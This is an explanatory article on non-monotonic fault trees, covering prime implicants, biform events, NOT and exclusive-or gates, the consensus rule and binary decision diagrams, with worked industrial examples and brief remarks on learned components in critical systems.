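# Non-monotonic fault trees and the safety analysis of learned components in critical systems

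## What is a fault tree, and what does it assume about failures?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event in an engineered system back to the combinations of smaller failures that can cause it. The unwanted event, such as an explosion or the loss of an engine, is at the top of the diagram and is called the top event. Logic gates connect it to its immediate causes, those causes to their own causes, and so on down to the basic events, which are component failures that the analyst chooses not to break down further. Analysts in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and the chemical industry use fault trees to find weak points in a design and to estimate the probability of the top event.

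Watson developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s (Andrews and Beeson, *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, 2003). It was first used on a ballistic missile under study at Bell Labs (Ruijters and Stoelinga, *Fault Tree Analysis*, 2015). The US nuclear regulator issued a handbook on it in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and NASA began to use it more widely after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

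A fault tree covers a single top event and includes only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, a limit that Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) point out in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. Any cause that nobody thought of is therefore missing from the tree. The handbook lists human errors and software errors as possible faults, along with hardware failures.

A neural network is software that computes a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Designers use neural networks for tasks whose rules are hard to write by hand, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image or steering a vehicle from sensor readings. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the pre- and post-processing it needs. When a learned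 component sits between a camera and a brake, its wrong output can help cause a collision, so the fault tree for the collision needs a basic event such as "detector misses the pedestrian". This is a basic event like a stuck valve, and it either has occurred or has not.

### A small tree and its minimal cut sets

The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. These two gates are enough to describe a fair amount of machinery. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) uses only these gates in a worked example about an industrial safety function, in which equipment must detect a hazard and then operate valves to contain it.

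Sensors S1 and S2 and logic solver L1 form one detection path, which fails if any of the three fails. Sensor S3 and relay R1 form another path, which fails if either of them fails. Detection fails only if both paths fail. Two valves, V1 and V2, are downstream of detection. Either valve can contain the hazard alone, so containment fails only if both valves fail. The top event, failure of the safety function, occurs if detection or containment fails.

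Let each label stand for a variable that is 1 if the part has failed and 0 if it works, and write ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT. The tree then becomes a formula:

φ = ((S1 ∨ S2 ∨ L1) ∧ (S3 ∨ R1)) ∨ (V1 ∧ V2)

The tree's structure function, φ, takes the state of every component and returns 1 if the top event occurs and 0 otherwise.

A cut set is any set of basic events that makes the structure function equal to 1. It is minimal if it contains no smaller cut set. These definitions follow *BFL* (2022), which introduces a logic for reasoning about fault trees. In the example, {S1, S3, V1} is a cut set, but V1 is unnecessary, and removing it leaves the minimal cut set {S1, S3}. To find all the minimal cut sets, Jahanian uses a procedure called MOCUS, which starts from the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate go into separate sets, because each is sufficient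 alone, while the inputs of an AND gate stay together in one set.

| Gates replaced | Sets after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Top event (OR) | {detection fails}, {both valves fail} |
| Detection fails (AND), both valves fail (AND) | {path 1 down, path 2 down}, {V1, V2} |
| Path 1 down (OR) | {S1, path 2 down}, {S2, path 2 down}, {L1, path 2 down}, {V1, V2} |
| Path 2 down (OR) | {S1, S3}, {S1, R1}, {S2, S3}, {S2, R1}, {L1, S3}, {L1, R1}, {V1, V2} |

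No set in the last row contains another, so these seven pairs are the minimal cut sets, and the design has no single point of failure.

Expanding a fault tree's formula often produces redundant combinations that have to be struck out. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer that fails only when both of its processing units fail. Leaving its memory aside, each unit fails if its own processor (C1 or C2) or the shared power supply (PS) fails. Expanding (C1 ∨ PS) ∧ (C2 ∨ PS) gives {C1, C2}, {C1, PS}, {PS, C2} and {PS}. Since {PS} is enough on its own, the two mixed pairs are redundant, and the duplicated units depend on a single part. Because events can be shared in this way, *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines a fault tree as a directed acyclic graph rather than a strict tree, so branches may meet again lower down but never form a loop.

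### Monotonicity and relevance

In the seven-event tree, one more failure never makes things better. To state this exactly, let x be the state of all the components, let (1ᵢ, x) be the same state with component i failed, and let (0ᵢ, x) be the same state with component i working. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams*, set out two conditions:

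- Monotonicity: φ(1ᵢ, x) ≥ φ(0ᵢ, x) for every component i and every x.
- Relevance: for every component i, φ(1ᵢ, x) ≠ φ(0ᵢ, x) for at least one x.

Engineers call a tree coherent if it is monotonic and all its components are relevant. Monotonicity means that a failure never removes the top event and, equivalently, that a repair never triggers it. A component is relevant if its state affects the top event for at least one combination of the other components' states. In A ∨ (A ∧ B), B is irrelevant because the expression always equals A, so the tree is monotonic but not coherent in the strict sense. An analyst can delete an irrelevant component, but non-monotonicity is harder to deal with. "Non-coherent" usually refers to non-monotonic trees, so "non-monotonic" is the clearer term for them.

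A tree of AND and OR gates over failure events is always monotonic. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, this means that if a set of failures leads to the top event, so does every set that contains it. If one working component fails, its value changes from 0 to 1. An AND gate outputs the minimum of its inputs and an OR gate the maximum, and neither can fall when no input falls. The gates just above the component therefore stay as they are or switch from 0 to 1, and the same holds for the gates above those, up to the top event. A voting gate, whose output occurs if at least k of its N inputs do, is also monotonic, because an extra failure cannot lower the count.

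The proof assumes that every basic event is a failure, as Andrews and Beeson state explicitly. Suppose that an analyst joins the events "pump runs" and "safety valve fails" with an AND gate. The tree contains no NOT gate, but a running pump is a working pump, so in terms of failures the tree is V ∧ ¬P, where V is the failure of the valve and P is the failure of the pump. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention such a plant, in which a failed safety valve and a working pump can lead to an explosion and a failed pump always prevents it. An exclusive-OR gate, whose output occurs if exactly one of its two inputs does, similarly hides a NOT.

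Nor does a visible NOT gate prove that monotonicity has gone:

A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) = A ∨ B

Both sides equal 1 when A is 1 and B when A is 0. People tend to write the left-hand form because they think in sequence (the first barrier fails, or it holds and something else goes wrong), but the negation in it is redundant. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews count a tree as coherent if the analyst can eliminate its NOT logic, and Jahanian regards the presence of negating gates as a quick test with exceptions. The reliable test is to examine the function itself, comparing φ(1ᵢ, x) with φ(0ᵢ, x) for each component i in every state of the other components, to see whether the component's failure ever takes φ from 1 to 0.

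Some authors use 1 to mean working rather than failed, so readers who go to the literature should check the coding first. Jahanian uses 1 for working when he defines coherence, although the rest of his paper uses failure events. The university course appendix *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* also uses 1 for working. The monotonicity condition looks the same under either coding, because the states of the components and the system flip together, but AND and OR swap. For example, the appendix describes a system that works if component 1 and at least one of components 2 and 3 work. Its formula is x₁(1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)) with 1 for working, and x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) with 1 for failed.

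### What monotonicity guarantees

In a monotonic tree, the minimal cut sets describe every cause of the top event. The event occurs exactly when the failed components include all the members of at least one minimal cut set. Jahanian's seven components have 2⁷ = 128 joint states, the top event occurs in 95 of them, and seven pairs account for all 95. This short list is enough only because the tree is monotonic. By itself, the cut set {S1, S3} means only that the safety function fails when S1 and S3 are down and everything else works. Monotonicity implies that the function also fails when other components are down too. Without it, each cut set would also have to specify which components must still be working.

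Monotonicity also justifies the common practice of assuming the worst about a poorly understood component. Setting a component to failed can never lower φ, so if the top event does not occur with the component failed, it does not occur with the component working either. One evaluation therefore covers both cases, and with ten unknown components, setting all ten to failed covers all 1,024 combinations. This may be the most useful guarantee for a learned component. An analyst with no trustworthy failure probability for a neural network can treat the network as failed and show that the rest of the system still prevents the top event. This argument does not hold if a failure of the network could prevent an accident, because "failed" is then no longer guaranteed to be the worst case.

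Simple upper bounds on probability come with the property too. Let Q be the probability of the top event and Q₁ to Qₘ the probabilities of the m minimal cut sets. If components fail independently, each Qₖ is the product of the failure probabilities of its members, and in a monotonic tree

Q ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ) ≤ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₘ

Jahanian credits the product bound in the middle to Esary and Proschan. It holds because the occurrence of one minimal cut set in a monotonic tree never makes another less probable. For example, {S1, S3} and {S1, R1} share a member, so the occurrence of one makes the other more probable. The chance that no cut set occurs is therefore at least as high as it would be if the cut sets were independent. Jahanian assumes coherence for the whole chain, which is slightly stricter than necessary. The plain sum is a safe upper bound for any list that covers every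 cause, since overlaps can only make the true probability smaller. The sharper product bound can fail when one cause needs a part to be broken and another needs the same part to work.

When failures are rare, the bounds are very close to the exact probability. Jahanian gives each sensor a probability of about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ of being out of action, the logic solver 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, the relay 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and each valve 6.6 × 10⁻³. The product bound is 4.497 × 10⁻⁵, and both the exact probability and the plain sum agree with it to four figures. The pair of valves contributes about 95 per cent of the total, so an engineer with money to spend on improvements should start with the valves.

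Spending it cannot backfire, either. Write qᵢ for the failure probability of component i and split the probability of the top event according to the state of that component:

Q = qᵢ · P(φ(1ᵢ, x) = 1) + (1 − qᵢ) · P(φ(0ᵢ, x) = 1)

Monotonicity makes P(φ(1ᵢ, x) = 1) at least as large as P(φ(0ᵢ, x) = 1), so lowering qᵢ either lowers Q or leaves it unchanged. Making one part more reliable therefore cannot make the system less safe, provided the other parts stay as reliable as they were.

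Monotonicity comes partly from the systems themselves and partly from how people draw the trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts not to mix successes with faults. Their "No Miracles Rule" says that if a component's normal functioning passes a fault sequence on, the analyst should assume that the component functions normally, and so can't count on a lucky failure to stop the accident. In the pump and safety valve example, this means assuming that the pump is running, which reduces V ∧ ¬P to V. A monotonic tree obtained by treating every required working state as certain is a coherent approximation. It is conservative, since V is 1 whenever V ∧ ¬P is, but it omits the fact that a pump failure would have prevented the explosion. A plant with a monotonic fault tree may therefore still behave non-monotonically.

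### Prime implicants and biform events

If working components can contribute to the top event, a list of failed components no longer fully describes a cause. The prime implicant then replaces the minimal cut set. It is a minimal combination of failed and working components that guarantees the top event whatever the remaining components do. The prime implicants of a monotonic tree are its minimal cut sets, but the reliability researcher Rauzy notes that the two notions differ in non-monotonic trees.

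Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews illustrate this with a road junction. Car A, with car B behind it, approaches a red light, while car C has the right of way across the junction. Let A mean that car A fails to stop, B that car B fails to stop and C that car C fails to continue. For a collision,

φ = (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)
with the prime implicants {A, ¬C}, {¬A, B} and {B, ¬C}.

Either car A runs the light and hits car C, or car A stops and car B drives into the back of it. If car B does not stop and car C is crossing, there will be a collision whatever car A does. This combination, {B, ¬C}, is a prime implicant even though it does not appear in the formula. Replacing gates with their inputs does not find such combinations, so analysts need other algorithms.

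Car A's failure to stop causes a collision if car C is crossing and car B brakes in time. It prevents one if car C has stalled and car B is not going to stop, because car A drives clear of the junction instead of standing in car B's path. A basic event is biform if it contributes to the top event by occurring in some situations and by not occurring in others. *On the Exact Analysis of Non-Coherent Fault Trees*, which describes a software package for such trees, uses the term "double form" and sorts the remaining variables into single positive and single negated. Whether an event is biform again depends on the tree's Boolean function, not on how the tree is drawn. In A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), A appears both with and without a negation, but the formula simplifies to A ∨ B, so A is not biform.

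Event C appears only negated, so we can replace ¬C with a new event D, which means that car C does continue. The formula becomes (A ∧ D) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), in which D behaves like any ordinary basic event. The pump that must be running for an explosion can be relabelled in the same way. If no event in a tree is biform, relabelling makes the whole tree monotonic in its new variables, and the minimal cut sets and the product bound are available again. The engineer has to remember what the new labels mean. The worst case for D is that car C drives normally, so the probability of D is close to 1, and a more dependable car C makes the collision more probable.

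The same relabeling does not work for car A. If E means that car A stops, the formula becomes (¬E ∧ D) ∨ (E ∧ B), which only moves the negation from one half to the other. No label can remove the negation, because neither stopping nor driving on is worse in every situation. An analyst who knows nothing about car A's brakes has to work through both cases.

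## When does the failure of one part prevent an accident?

The road junction is a classroom exercise. In industrial fault trees, NOT gates often appear because a plant can end up in several bad states and the analyst wants the causes of one of them, whose description includes equipment that still works. If that equipment fails too, the top event no longer holds, but the plant may just be in a different bad state.

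### A warning without a shutdown

Andrews, in *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis* (2001), introduced a gas detection system that Andrews and Beeson took up again in their work on component importance. Two sensors, D1 and D2, watch a confined space for leaks and report to a logic unit, LU. When either sensor reports gas, the logic unit has to shut the process down through relay R1, cut the electricity in the affected area through relay R2, and warn the operator with a lamp and siren, L. Each function fails if its own device fails, if the logic unit fails or if both sensors fail:

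- shutdown fails = R1 ∨ LU ∨ (D1 ∧ D2)
- isolation fails = R2 ∨ LU ∨ (D1 ∧ D2)
- warning fails = L ∨ LU ∨ (D1 ∧ D2)

The top event is a leak in which the operator gets the warning but shutdown and power isolation both fail. An analyst who allows only AND and OR gates over failures has no way to express "the operator gets the warning". The obvious course is to leave that condition out and join the first two lines with an AND gate, which gives

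LU ∨ (D1 ∧ D2) ∨ (R1 ∧ R2)

Two of these three minimal cut sets are false. If the logic unit or both sensors have failed, nothing switches the siren on, so the operator gets no warning and the top event cannot occur. Only {R1, R2} is a real cause. Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008), in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, credit the discovery of such "false" cut sets to Andrews's conference paper *To not or not to not!!* (2000).

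A NOT gate over the third line removes them. The warning works if the siren and the logic unit work and at least one sensor does, which is ¬L ∧ ¬LU ∧ (¬D1 ∨ ¬D2). Joined to the other two lines, this contradicts every cause that contains LU or both sensors, and what remains is

R1 ∧ R2 ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬LU ∧ (¬D1 ∨ ¬D2)

Multiplied out, this gives two prime implicants, one for each sensor, and they are the two that Andrews and Beeson list.

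If every part independently has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action, the exact probability of the top event, given a leak, is about 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. The tree without the NOT gate gives about 1.02 × 10⁻², which is roughly a hundred times too high. Nearly all of that figure comes from the logic unit, so an engineer who trusted it would spend money on the wrong part.

A coherent approximation can be more accurate than this. If the analyst multiplies out the full formula, removes the contradictions and only then treats the working states as certain, only {R1, R2} remains, with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The error comes from dropping the NOT branch while it still shares parts with the rest of the tree.

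### A wrong value or no value

Sharvia and Papadopoulos study a primary component, A1, with a standby, A2. Two upstream components, S1 and S2, process a common input and pass their results to whichever of A1 and A2 is active. A monitor, M, starts A2 when A1's output stops. A1 and A2 each need both results. If one is missing, they compute a wrong value, and if both are missing, they produce nothing.

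Let S1 and S2 also stand for the events in which those components go silent, V1 and V2 for the events in which they deliver a biased value, and In for the loss of the common input. The system has two top events. There is no output if the primary has stopped and the standby does not deliver:

(A1 ∨ (S1 ∧ S2) ∨ In) ∧ (M ∨ A2 ∨ (S1 ∧ S2) ∨ In)
= In ∨ (S1 ∧ S2) ∨ (A1 ∧ M) ∨ (A1 ∧ A2)

This tree is monotonic and causes no trouble. The tree for a wrong value does. With only AND and OR gates, the analyst has to write that the primary gives a wrong value if either upstream component delivers a biased value or delivers nothing. S1 delivers nothing if it fails or the common input is lost, and the same goes for S2. The standby depends on the same two components, so switching to it adds no new cause, and the result is

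V1 ∨ V2 ∨ S1 ∨ S2 ∨ In

The cut set {In} is spurious because losing the common input stops both S1 and S2, so the system produces no output. The cut set {S1} is correct when S1 fails alone, but in a monotonic tree it also covers the state in which S2 has failed too, when the system again produces no output.

To repair the tree, Sharvia and Papadopoulos require that exactly one of the two results is missing. The half in which only S1's result is missing is (S1 ∨ In) ∧ ¬(S2 ∨ In), which simplifies to S1 ∧ ¬S2 ∧ ¬In. With its mirror image for S2, the tree becomes

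V1 ∨ V2 ∨ (S1 ∧ ¬S2 ∧ ¬In) ∨ (S2 ∧ ¬S1 ∧ ¬In)

The loss of the common input has gone from the list of causes, and S1 and S2 are now biform events.

The representation that Sharvia and Papadopoulos call accurate is still wrong in some cases. If S1, A1 and M have all failed, the primary does not work and nothing starts the standby, so there is no output, yet the formula still indicates a wrong output value. The same happens if V1 and In occur together. NOT gates remove only the impossible combinations that the analyst thought to exclude. A complete repair would join the whole expression by an AND gate to the negation of the no-output tree.

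Sharvia and Papadopoulos are extending HiP-HOPS, a method in which software draws the fault tree. Engineers describe once how each type of component responds to faulty inputs and keep the description in a library. The software then works backwards through a model of the system, from the actuators to the inputs, and substitutes one description into the next. A competent analyst drawing the tree by hand might know not to list In as a cause of a wrong value, but the software can exclude it only if the component's description does, so the descriptions need a NOT operator.

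### The exclusive-or gate

"Exactly one of two" is an exclusive-or, a gate that engineers were already arguing about in the late 1970s, over a fault tree that Lapp and Powers had produced for a nitric acid cooler. A simplified cooling loop, not theirs, shows why the gate is tempting. A sensor measures the temperature of the acid and a valve adjusts the flow of cooling water. If only one of them is connected backwards, the valve closes when it should open and the acid overheats. If both are backwards, the two errors cancel and the loop cools the acid as intended. Overheating from reversed connections is therefore an exclusive-or of the two errors, and an ordinary OR gate would wrongly include the case where both are reversed.

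Stamatelatos and colleagues include an exclusive-or gate among their symbols but consider the numerical difference from an ordinary OR gate "generally so insignificant that the distinction is not usually necessary". They are right for independent inputs. If the two errors have probabilities p and q, the OR gate gives p + q − pq and the exclusive-or gate gives p + q − 2pq, a difference of pq. When p and q are both one in a thousand, this difference is about one two-thousandth of the OR gate's result.

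The standby system is a counterexample because its two inputs share a cause. If S1, S2 and In each have a probability of 10⁻³, the probability that at least one result is missing is about 3 × 10⁻³, but the probability that exactly one is missing is about 2 × 10⁻³. The OR gate therefore overstates the probability for this part of the tree by about half, however rare the failures are.

The meaning of an exclusive-or gate with more than two inputs can depend on the software, according to the same handbook. In electronic logic, the output occurs when an odd number of inputs occur, so three failures out of three would trigger a gate that the analyst took to mean "exactly one".

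### Event trees, phases and impossible combinations

An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree. It starts from something that has gone wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails, until every path ends in an outcome. *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* (Andrews and Dunnett, 2000) uses the example of a gas release on an offshore platform, with branches for whether the gas detection system and the isolation valve work. Each failure can have its own fault tree, and the corresponding success is the negation of that tree, so the method includes NOT logic.

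Shared parts cause the same trouble here as in the gas detection system. Suppose that detection fails if the detector (D) or a power supply (P) fails, and that isolation fails if the valve (V) or the same power supply fails. On the path where detection works and isolation does not,

¬(D ∨ P) ∧ (V ∨ P) = V ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬P

Without the success branch, the expression would be V ∨ P. A power failure would then count as a cause on this path and again on the path where both systems fail. If every probability is 1 per cent, the estimate for this path rises from about 0.98 to 1.99 per cent.

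Sharvia and Papadopoulos note that missions with several phases need a similar exclusion. A spacecraft can crash on landing only if it survived the launch, so the top event "lost on landing" is A ∧ ¬P, where A is the landing failure and P is an earlier loss. A launch failure prevents this top event, but it is not a safety measure, because the spacecraft is lost anyway.

Other NOT gates only express the fact that a part cannot be in two states at once, such as a valve being both stuck open and stuck shut. Twigg, Ramesh and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling mutually exclusive events in fault trees*, build gates for such pairs from independent events, AND gates and NOT gates. For example, if X means "stuck shut", then "stuck open" can be ¬X ∧ Y, with the probability of Y chosen to give "stuck open" the right probability.

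This kind of exclusion often makes almost no difference to the result. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two parallel valves. At least one must open, and both must be closed again at the end. Each fails to open with probability 10⁻⁴ and fails to close with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, but a valve that never opened cannot fail to close. For a single operation, allowing for this lowers the failure probability by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ out of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is small enough to ignore.

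### Which failures really remove a hazard?

Most of these NOT gates disappear if the analyst asks a broader question. In the gas detection system, take as the top event that shutdown and isolation both fail, whether or not the operator gets a warning. Its structure function is LU ∨ (D1 ∧ D2) ∨ (R1 ∧ R2), the very expression that contained two false cut sets before. All three are now true, because the question has changed. In the standby system, "no output or a wrong value" has the structure function

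V1 ∨ V2 ∨ S1 ∨ S2 ∨ In ∨ (A1 ∧ M) ∨ (A1 ∧ A2)

which is monotonic. For the spacecraft, P ∨ (A ∧ ¬P) is just P ∨ A.

An analyst can test whether any failure really improves the outcome by replacing the top event with "this outcome or any outcome at least as bad" and checking whether the new structure function is monotonic. If it is monotonic, no component failure takes the plant from the original outcome to a milder one. Otherwise, at least one failure can leave the plant better off. The test works for any part, including a learned component, but it requires a ranking of outcomes by severity, which the formula does not contain.

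In the standby system, whether the second failure helps depends on how the outcomes are ranked. Sharvia and Papadopoulos remark that for a vehicle's brakes, braking by the wrong amount may still be better than not braking. If so, the second failure makes matters worse, because it turns a wrong value into silence. For a machine that comes to rest safely when its commands stop, silence is the better outcome and the second failure removes a hazard, even though the Boolean function is the same as for the brakes.

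In some cases, the failure of one part clearly prevents an accident. In the plant with a pump and a safety valve, a failed pump prevents the explosion. Johnston and Matthews, in a 1983 report for the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority that Sharvia and Papadopoulos summarise, give the example of a damaged oil pipe, which leaks only while oil is flowing through it, so a failure that stops the flow also stops the leak. In a high-pressure gas line, an isolation valve that closes in response to one leak can burst the pipe further upstream, and a valve that fails to close prevents that burst.

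| Case | Failure that removes the top event | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Gas detection | Logic unit, siren or the last working sensor | Leak with no shutdown, no isolation and no warning |
| Event-tree path | Detection system | Leak neither detected nor isolated |
| Spacecraft landing | Loss during launch | Mission lost earlier |
| Standby pair | The second of S1 and S2 | No output; better or worse depending on the machine |
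| Reversed cooling loop | The second reversal | Loop cools correctly |
| Damaged oil pipe | Oil supply | No leak |
| Pump and safety valve | Pump | No explosion |

### The case against NOT gates

Engineers have raised several objections to non-monotonic trees, one of which is about design. As Andrews and Beeson describe it, a system in which working components contribute to failure is intuitively a bad design. According to Sharvia and Papadopoulos, the usual advice was to revise the design rather than complicate the analysis.

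This objection does not apply to most of the cases in the table. The working siren in the gas detection system does not contribute to any harm. It is in the tree because it helps to define the outcome, and no redesign would remove it. A pipe that leaks only when it contains oil is not badly designed for that reason, because hazardous plants contain pressure, heat and moving fluid, and some components must work to maintain them. The objection is stronger where a safety device creates a new danger by working, as the isolation valve on the gas line does. A redesign may well be the right response there, but the engineer must first discover the problem, and a tree that omits working states does not show it.

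Another objection to including helpful failures in a fault tree comes from the No Miracles Rule. Sharvia and Papadopoulos take the original Fault Tree Handbook to mean that such failures should be left out because they are very unlikely. As Stamatelatos and colleagues print it, the rule is about what to assume rather than how often things happen, although the commentary does call a helpful failure "miraculous and totally unexpected". The commentary adds the converse, that if normal functioning would block a fault sequence, faults must defeat it before the sequence can continue.

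The no-miracles rule is still a sound guard against wishful thinking, because an analyst should not count on a pump happening to break at the right moment. But the rule does not cover an operator who switches the pump off on purpose, since that is no miracle. It also does not help when one component appears in two branches. In the branch "the operator gets the warning", an analyst following the rule assumes that the logic unit works, but in the branch "shutdown fails", the logic unit is a possible fault. An analyst who applies the rule one branch at a time therefore treats the logic unit as working and broken at once, which produces the false cut sets.

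The handbook tells analysts not to mix successes with faults, but its symbols are less strict. They include a "house event" for things that normally happen and are not faults, and an exclusive-or gate, which contains a negation.

A more technical argument is that components nearly always work. If A is a failure, the probability of ¬A is close to 1, so leaving ¬A out hardly changes the result. Johnston and Matthews replied that this is not always true, for instance when a component operates outside its specifications. Sharvia and Papadopoulos give the example of an electrical supply in a storm. If the supply has only a 70 per cent chance of surviving, treating it as certain to work overstates the probability of an accident that needs electricity by about 43 per cent (a factor of 1/0.7).

 

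That is an error on the safe side, and many analysts could accept it. The gas detection system reveals a worse flaw in the argument. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the warning works about 98 per cent of the time, which is close enough to certain. But it never works when the logic unit has failed. The relevant probability is that of the working state given the rest of the cause, which can be zero if the two share a part. The approximation is therefore harmless when the working state is independent of the failures listed with it, but it can be badly wrong when they are dependent.

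The objection that non-monotonic analysis takes more work also still holds. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews observe in *An Efficient Real-time Method of Analysis for Non-coherent Fault Trees* that a non-monotonic tree usually has considerably more prime implicants than its monotonic version has minimal cut sets, and that the prime implicants tend to be longer. This is a substantial burden for a large plant, and the extra work would have no benefit for the two parallel valves.

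### Forced failures and the order of repairs

Supporters of NOT gates also claim that the extra detail is useful in itself. From the cut set {pipe damaged}, a designer learns only that a damaged pipe means a leak, but "pipe damaged and oil supply working" also suggests a remedy, which is to fit a device that shuts off the oil when it detects damage. Johnston and Matthews call the resulting state an "island of success". If the hazard is ¬A ∧ B and B has already failed, forcing A to fail as well removes the hazard.

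Coherent modelling can also provide this knowledge, although Sharvia and Papadopoulos argue that only non-coherent modelling can. If an analyst relabels the working supply as the event "oil is flowing", an ordinary AND gate gives the cut set {pipe damaged, oil is flowing}, which contains the same hint. An INHIBIT gate, which passes a fault on only if some condition holds, would also work. Sharvia and Papadopoulos object that an INHIBIT gate with a working state as its condition is still effectively a NOT gate. They are right about biform events, because relabelling cannot remove the negation. For the oil pipe, the tree only has to include the working state, whichever symbol represents it.

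An island of success is also safe only with respect to one top event. In the gas detection system, disabling the logic unit would count as an island of success for the top event "warned but not shut down", since it makes that event impossible. Before anyone deliberately causes a failure, the analyst has to check its effect in the fault trees for the other hazards.

Beeson's argument concerns repairs on a system that must stay in operation. Suppose that A ∧ B ∧ ¬C is a prime implicant for a catastrophe and that all three components have failed. The system is safe for the moment, but repairing C first would complete the prime implicant and cause the catastrophe. Sharvia and Papadopoulos conclude that C should be repaired last. If this is the only prime implicant, repairing either A or B before C is enough. A monotonic tree can't show which order is safe, because it would contain the cut set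 {A, B}. It would show the catastrophe as having already happened and imply that no repair could make things worse. This is the best practical argument for non-monotonic trees, because repairing the components in the wrong order causes the accident.

This reasoning holds only if the top event is worse than the state before the repair. Andrews and Beeson apply it to the gas detection system and say that when repairing the siren or the logic unit would cause the top event, it is vital not to repair them until other failures have been dealt with. Repairing the relays first is sensible if there is time. But with both relays broken and gas in the room, leaving the siren broken protects nobody, and repairing it causes the top event only in that the operator now hears about the leak. In the broader tree, whose top event is a leak with neither shutdown nor isolation, no repair can cause the top event,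 so there is no reason to leave the siren broken.

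## How are the causes of the top event found once failures can help?

An engineer needs the complete list of prime implicants to know which repairs could trigger the top event. MOCUS, which replaces each gate with its inputs, can miss some of them when a tree contains a biform event. The high-pressure gas line is a small example that shows why this happens and what to do about it.

In the version that Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews use, gas leaks from the section beyond an isolation valve, and a detection system orders the valve to close. If the valve stays open, gas builds up around the leak and explodes if there is an ignition source nearby. If the valve closes, pressure rises on the other side of it. A relief valve should then vent the gas, and if it does not, the pipe bursts next to a permanent ignition source. Take the leak as given, and let A mean that the isolation valve fails to close,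 B that there is an ignition source near the leak, and C that the relief valve fails to open. The structure function for an explosion is

φ = (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C)

### Pushing NOT gates down

In a real tree, a NOT gate may sit above a whole branch. An analyst might draw the right half of φ as the negation of "the upstream pipe is protected". The pipe is protected if the isolation valve stays open or the relief valve opens, so this half starts out as ¬(A ∨ ¬C). De Morgan's laws move the negation down to the basic events:

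- ¬(X ∧ Y) = ¬X ∨ ¬Y
- ¬(X ∨ Y) = ¬X ∧ ¬Y

Each step turns an AND gate into an OR gate or the reverse, and two negations in a row cancel. Here, ¬(A ∨ ¬C) becomes ¬A ∧ C. If another part of the tree uses the same branch without a negation, the software has to keep both versions of it, so the whole conversion can at most double the number of gates.

With negations only at the bottom of the tree, the analyst can treat A and ¬A as different inputs and expand the tree as usual. The analyst then removes any product that contains both an event and its negation, because it is impossible. For the gas line, the expansion gives {A, B} and {¬A, C}. Together, these products describe φ correctly in every state, but they are not all of its prime implicants.

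### The consensus rule

As at the road junction, the missing prime implicant leaves out the biform event. With an ignition source near the leak and a broken relief valve, there is an explosion whether or not the isolation valve closes. Neither B nor C is enough alone, so {B, C} is a prime implicant. The general rule, the consensus law, is

(X ∧ P) ∨ (¬X ∧ Q) = (X ∧ P) ∨ (¬X ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ Q)

where P and Q are any products that do not contain X or its negation. If P and Q contradict each other, P ∧ Q is impossible and adds nothing.

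An analyst finds every prime implicant by applying the rule repeatedly. Whenever one product contains an event and another contains its negation, the analyst adds the consensus of the two products to the list, then deletes any product that contains a shorter one. The list is complete when no pair yields anything new. Sharvia and Papadopoulos trace this method to a 1955 paper by Quine and recommend it as a correction to a simple 1981 algorithm that sometimes misses prime implicants.

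The same procedure removes redundant negations, such as the one in A ∨ (¬A ∧ B). The consensus of {A} and {¬A, B} is {B}, which replaces {¬A, B}.

Jahanian doubts that the extra implicant has much practical use. He calls the gas line's {B, C} a mathematical implication rather than a real scenario, because the state of the isolation valve is settled before the relief valve matters. He is right about how a single accident unfolds, since every explosion follows one of the two original products. But {B, C} is still useful to a maintenance manager. It is the only entry on the list that shows directly that, with the relief valve out of service and an ignition source in place, a more dependable isolation valve will not prevent an explosion after a leak.

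### The binary decision diagram and its paths

Comparing products in pairs becomes slow when there are thousands of them, so most modern algorithms start from a binary decision diagram. Bryant introduced these diagrams in 1986 to handle logic circuits. Each node represents one basic event and has two branches, labelled 1 for "failed" and 0 for "working". Every path ends in a 1 if the top event occurs and in a 0 if it does not.

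The diagram depends on the identity

φ = (A ∧ φ₁) ∨ (¬A ∧ φ₀)

where φ₁ is what remains of φ when A has failed and φ₀ what remains when A works. For the gas line, φ₁ = B and φ₀ = C. Applying the identity to A, then B, then C gives a full tree with seven nodes and eight endpoints. Rauzy, in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, reduces such a tree by merging identical parts and deleting any node whose two branches lead to the same place. Three nodes are left: A at the top, B on its 1 branch and C on its 0 branch.

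Software never draws the full tree. Andrews and Tolo, in *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, write ite(X, f, g) for "if X has failed, then f, else g" and build the diagram from the bottom of the fault tree upwards. To combine two diagrams that start with the same event, the software combines their 1 branches with each other and their 0 branches with each other:

- A ∧ B = ite(A, B, 0)
- ¬A ∧ C = ite(A, 0, C)
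- φ = ite(A, B ∨ 0, 0 ∨ C) = ite(A, B, C)

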